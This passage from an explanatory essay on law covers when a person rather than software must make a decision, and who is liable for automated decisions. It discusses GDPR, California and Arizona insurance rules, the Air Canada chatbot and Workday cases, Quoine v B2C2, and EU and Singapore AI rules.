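| **GDPR, Article 22** | The prohibition and the disclosure duties linked to it | Courts examine actual influence, and companies must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| **UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D** | The special safeguards | Involvement must be "meaningful", and draft guidance recommends a record |
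| **California's automated decision rules** | Notice, explanation and opt-out | The reviewer needs understanding, information and authority |
| **AI Act, Article 50(4)** | The notice on AI-generated text | Someone must hold editorial responsibility, but the article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be |
| **AB 3030** | The notice and contact instructions | The reviewer must be licensed or certified, but the statute requires no record of the review |

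The AI Act and AB 3030 rely largely on a person being accountable for the text. Editors and doctors may be deterred from careless approval because they could lose their reputation or, for doctors, their licence. But readers and patients have little reason to suspect that AI was involved, so they may never question the review.

Under all these exceptions, a company that claims human involvement sends no notice, so the affected person may not know there is a claim to challenge. The Uber drivers succeeded partly because they acted together and could take the dispute to a court or regulator with access to more information. A person acting alone would find it much harder to discover that a reviewer had spent two seconds on their case.

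### Denials that only a clinician may make

Some laws require human judgement rather than exempting decisions that involve it. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or other software deny care for lack of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent, licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

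This law would make doctors' signatures on denials inadequate if they hadn't opened the patients' files, as Cigna's doctors allegedly hadn't in 2022. An insurer would also find it hard to avoid the law by arguing that a list such as PxDx isn't an algorithm, because the law also covers other software tools. However, an insurer could still give a doctor the file and only a few seconds to read it, so enforcement depends on evidence such as which documents the doctor opened.

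California also requires insurers to include the name and telephone number of the responsible health professional when they notify a treating provider of a denial in writing. The provider can understand the clinical reasons and argue with the person who made the decision, which benefits the patient even if the patient never receives the name.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. This covers recommendations from junior employees as well as models, so an insurer can't avoid the rule by placing another person between the model and the director.

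State laws like these generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those plans. Two patients with the same insurer and similar illnesses may therefore have different rights to a decision made by a clinician.

### When the decision-maker changes who is liable

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a dispute over wrong information from the airline's chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel.

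Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt would have had essentially the same claim if an employee had given him the wrong information. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the ordinary principle that a business is responsible for the information it gives customers.

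Later in 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, took a similar view in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software. He alleged that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Lin let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, which in law means someone who acts on another's behalf. She reasoned that treating software differently from human decision-makers could undermine laws against discrimination. She didn't decide whether any discrimination had occurred.

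Nobody told Mobley whether software had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, and the judge accepted that this supported his claim that the process was automated. With a label stating whether a person or a model made the decision, he would not have had to infer this from the time of an email. The law treated software and people alike, but whether software was involved still mattered because Workday could be liable for the rejection only if its product had played a part in it.

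The legal analysis sometimes depends on whether a person or a program made the decision. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), heard by Singapore's Court of Appeal, a technical fault had led two parties' trading programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades and argued that they had resulted from a mistake. It had to show that the party that profited had known about the mistake. The programs couldn't know anything, so most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. He hadn't known that such a mistake would happen, so Quoine lost.

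If a human trader had accepted those prices, the court would have asked what the trader knew at the time, and the absurdity of the prices would have been strong evidence of bad faith. The programs in that case followed fixed instructions. It is less clear whose knowledge counts when an agent negotiates through a language model, because nobody may have anticipated the particular bargain.

Other laws give people an extra remedy when they deal with a machine. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a customer who mistakenly orders 20 coats instead of 2 from an automated website can cancel if the site offered no chance to correct the order. The customer must report the mistake promptly, return the coats, and not have benefited from them. This rule wouldn't apply if an employee had taken the same order by email.

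In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by defective software can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving that anyone was careless. If a defective model approved the deletion of a customer's family photographs, the customer could have a claim against the model's manufacturer. The customer would usually need another legal basis, such as negligence, if an employee had approved it by mistake.

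The operator remains responsible for its own duties whether a person or a model made the decision, though the difference may affect which other company is liable or what the claimant must prove. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising, explains that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility for personal information by having an agentic AI system do the work. Hodge (2026) had reported the same warning a month earlier in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

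### Decisions passed between software components

Nearly all these duties protect the person affected at the end of the process, while securities law protected investors in cases such as Presto's. None of these laws entitles the shop's finance clerk to know whether Dana or a model approved a refund, or requires an approval component to pass that information to the payment tool.

A few legal duties apply to steps within a process. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label automated moderation decisions, and the SCHUFA ruling covers a score that passes from one company to another. The AI Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to photographs on file. Under Article 14(5), generally nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can make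 exceptions for police and border control. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who checked the result. This is the clearest legal requirement to record human approvers, but it is one of the high-risk rules, which won't apply until December 2027.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and regular checks that this oversight works. It also recommends giving agents identities that can be traced to an accountable party and telling users when they are dealing with an agent. These recommendations would make it easier to follow a decision through a pipeline, but the framework is voluntary, so it does not require anyone to mark each approval as a person's or a model's.

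A company may still need that information from its suppliers to meet its own duties. If a lender's review firm doesn't disclose which decisions came from people, the lender can't tell which applicants are entitled to a notice or a human review, or prove that a person considered a particular application. In its advertising report, the ICO warns organisations that depend on suppliers not to rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. The lender would need a contractual right to see the firm's records of individual reviews, and it has to secure that right before a regulator asks for the records.
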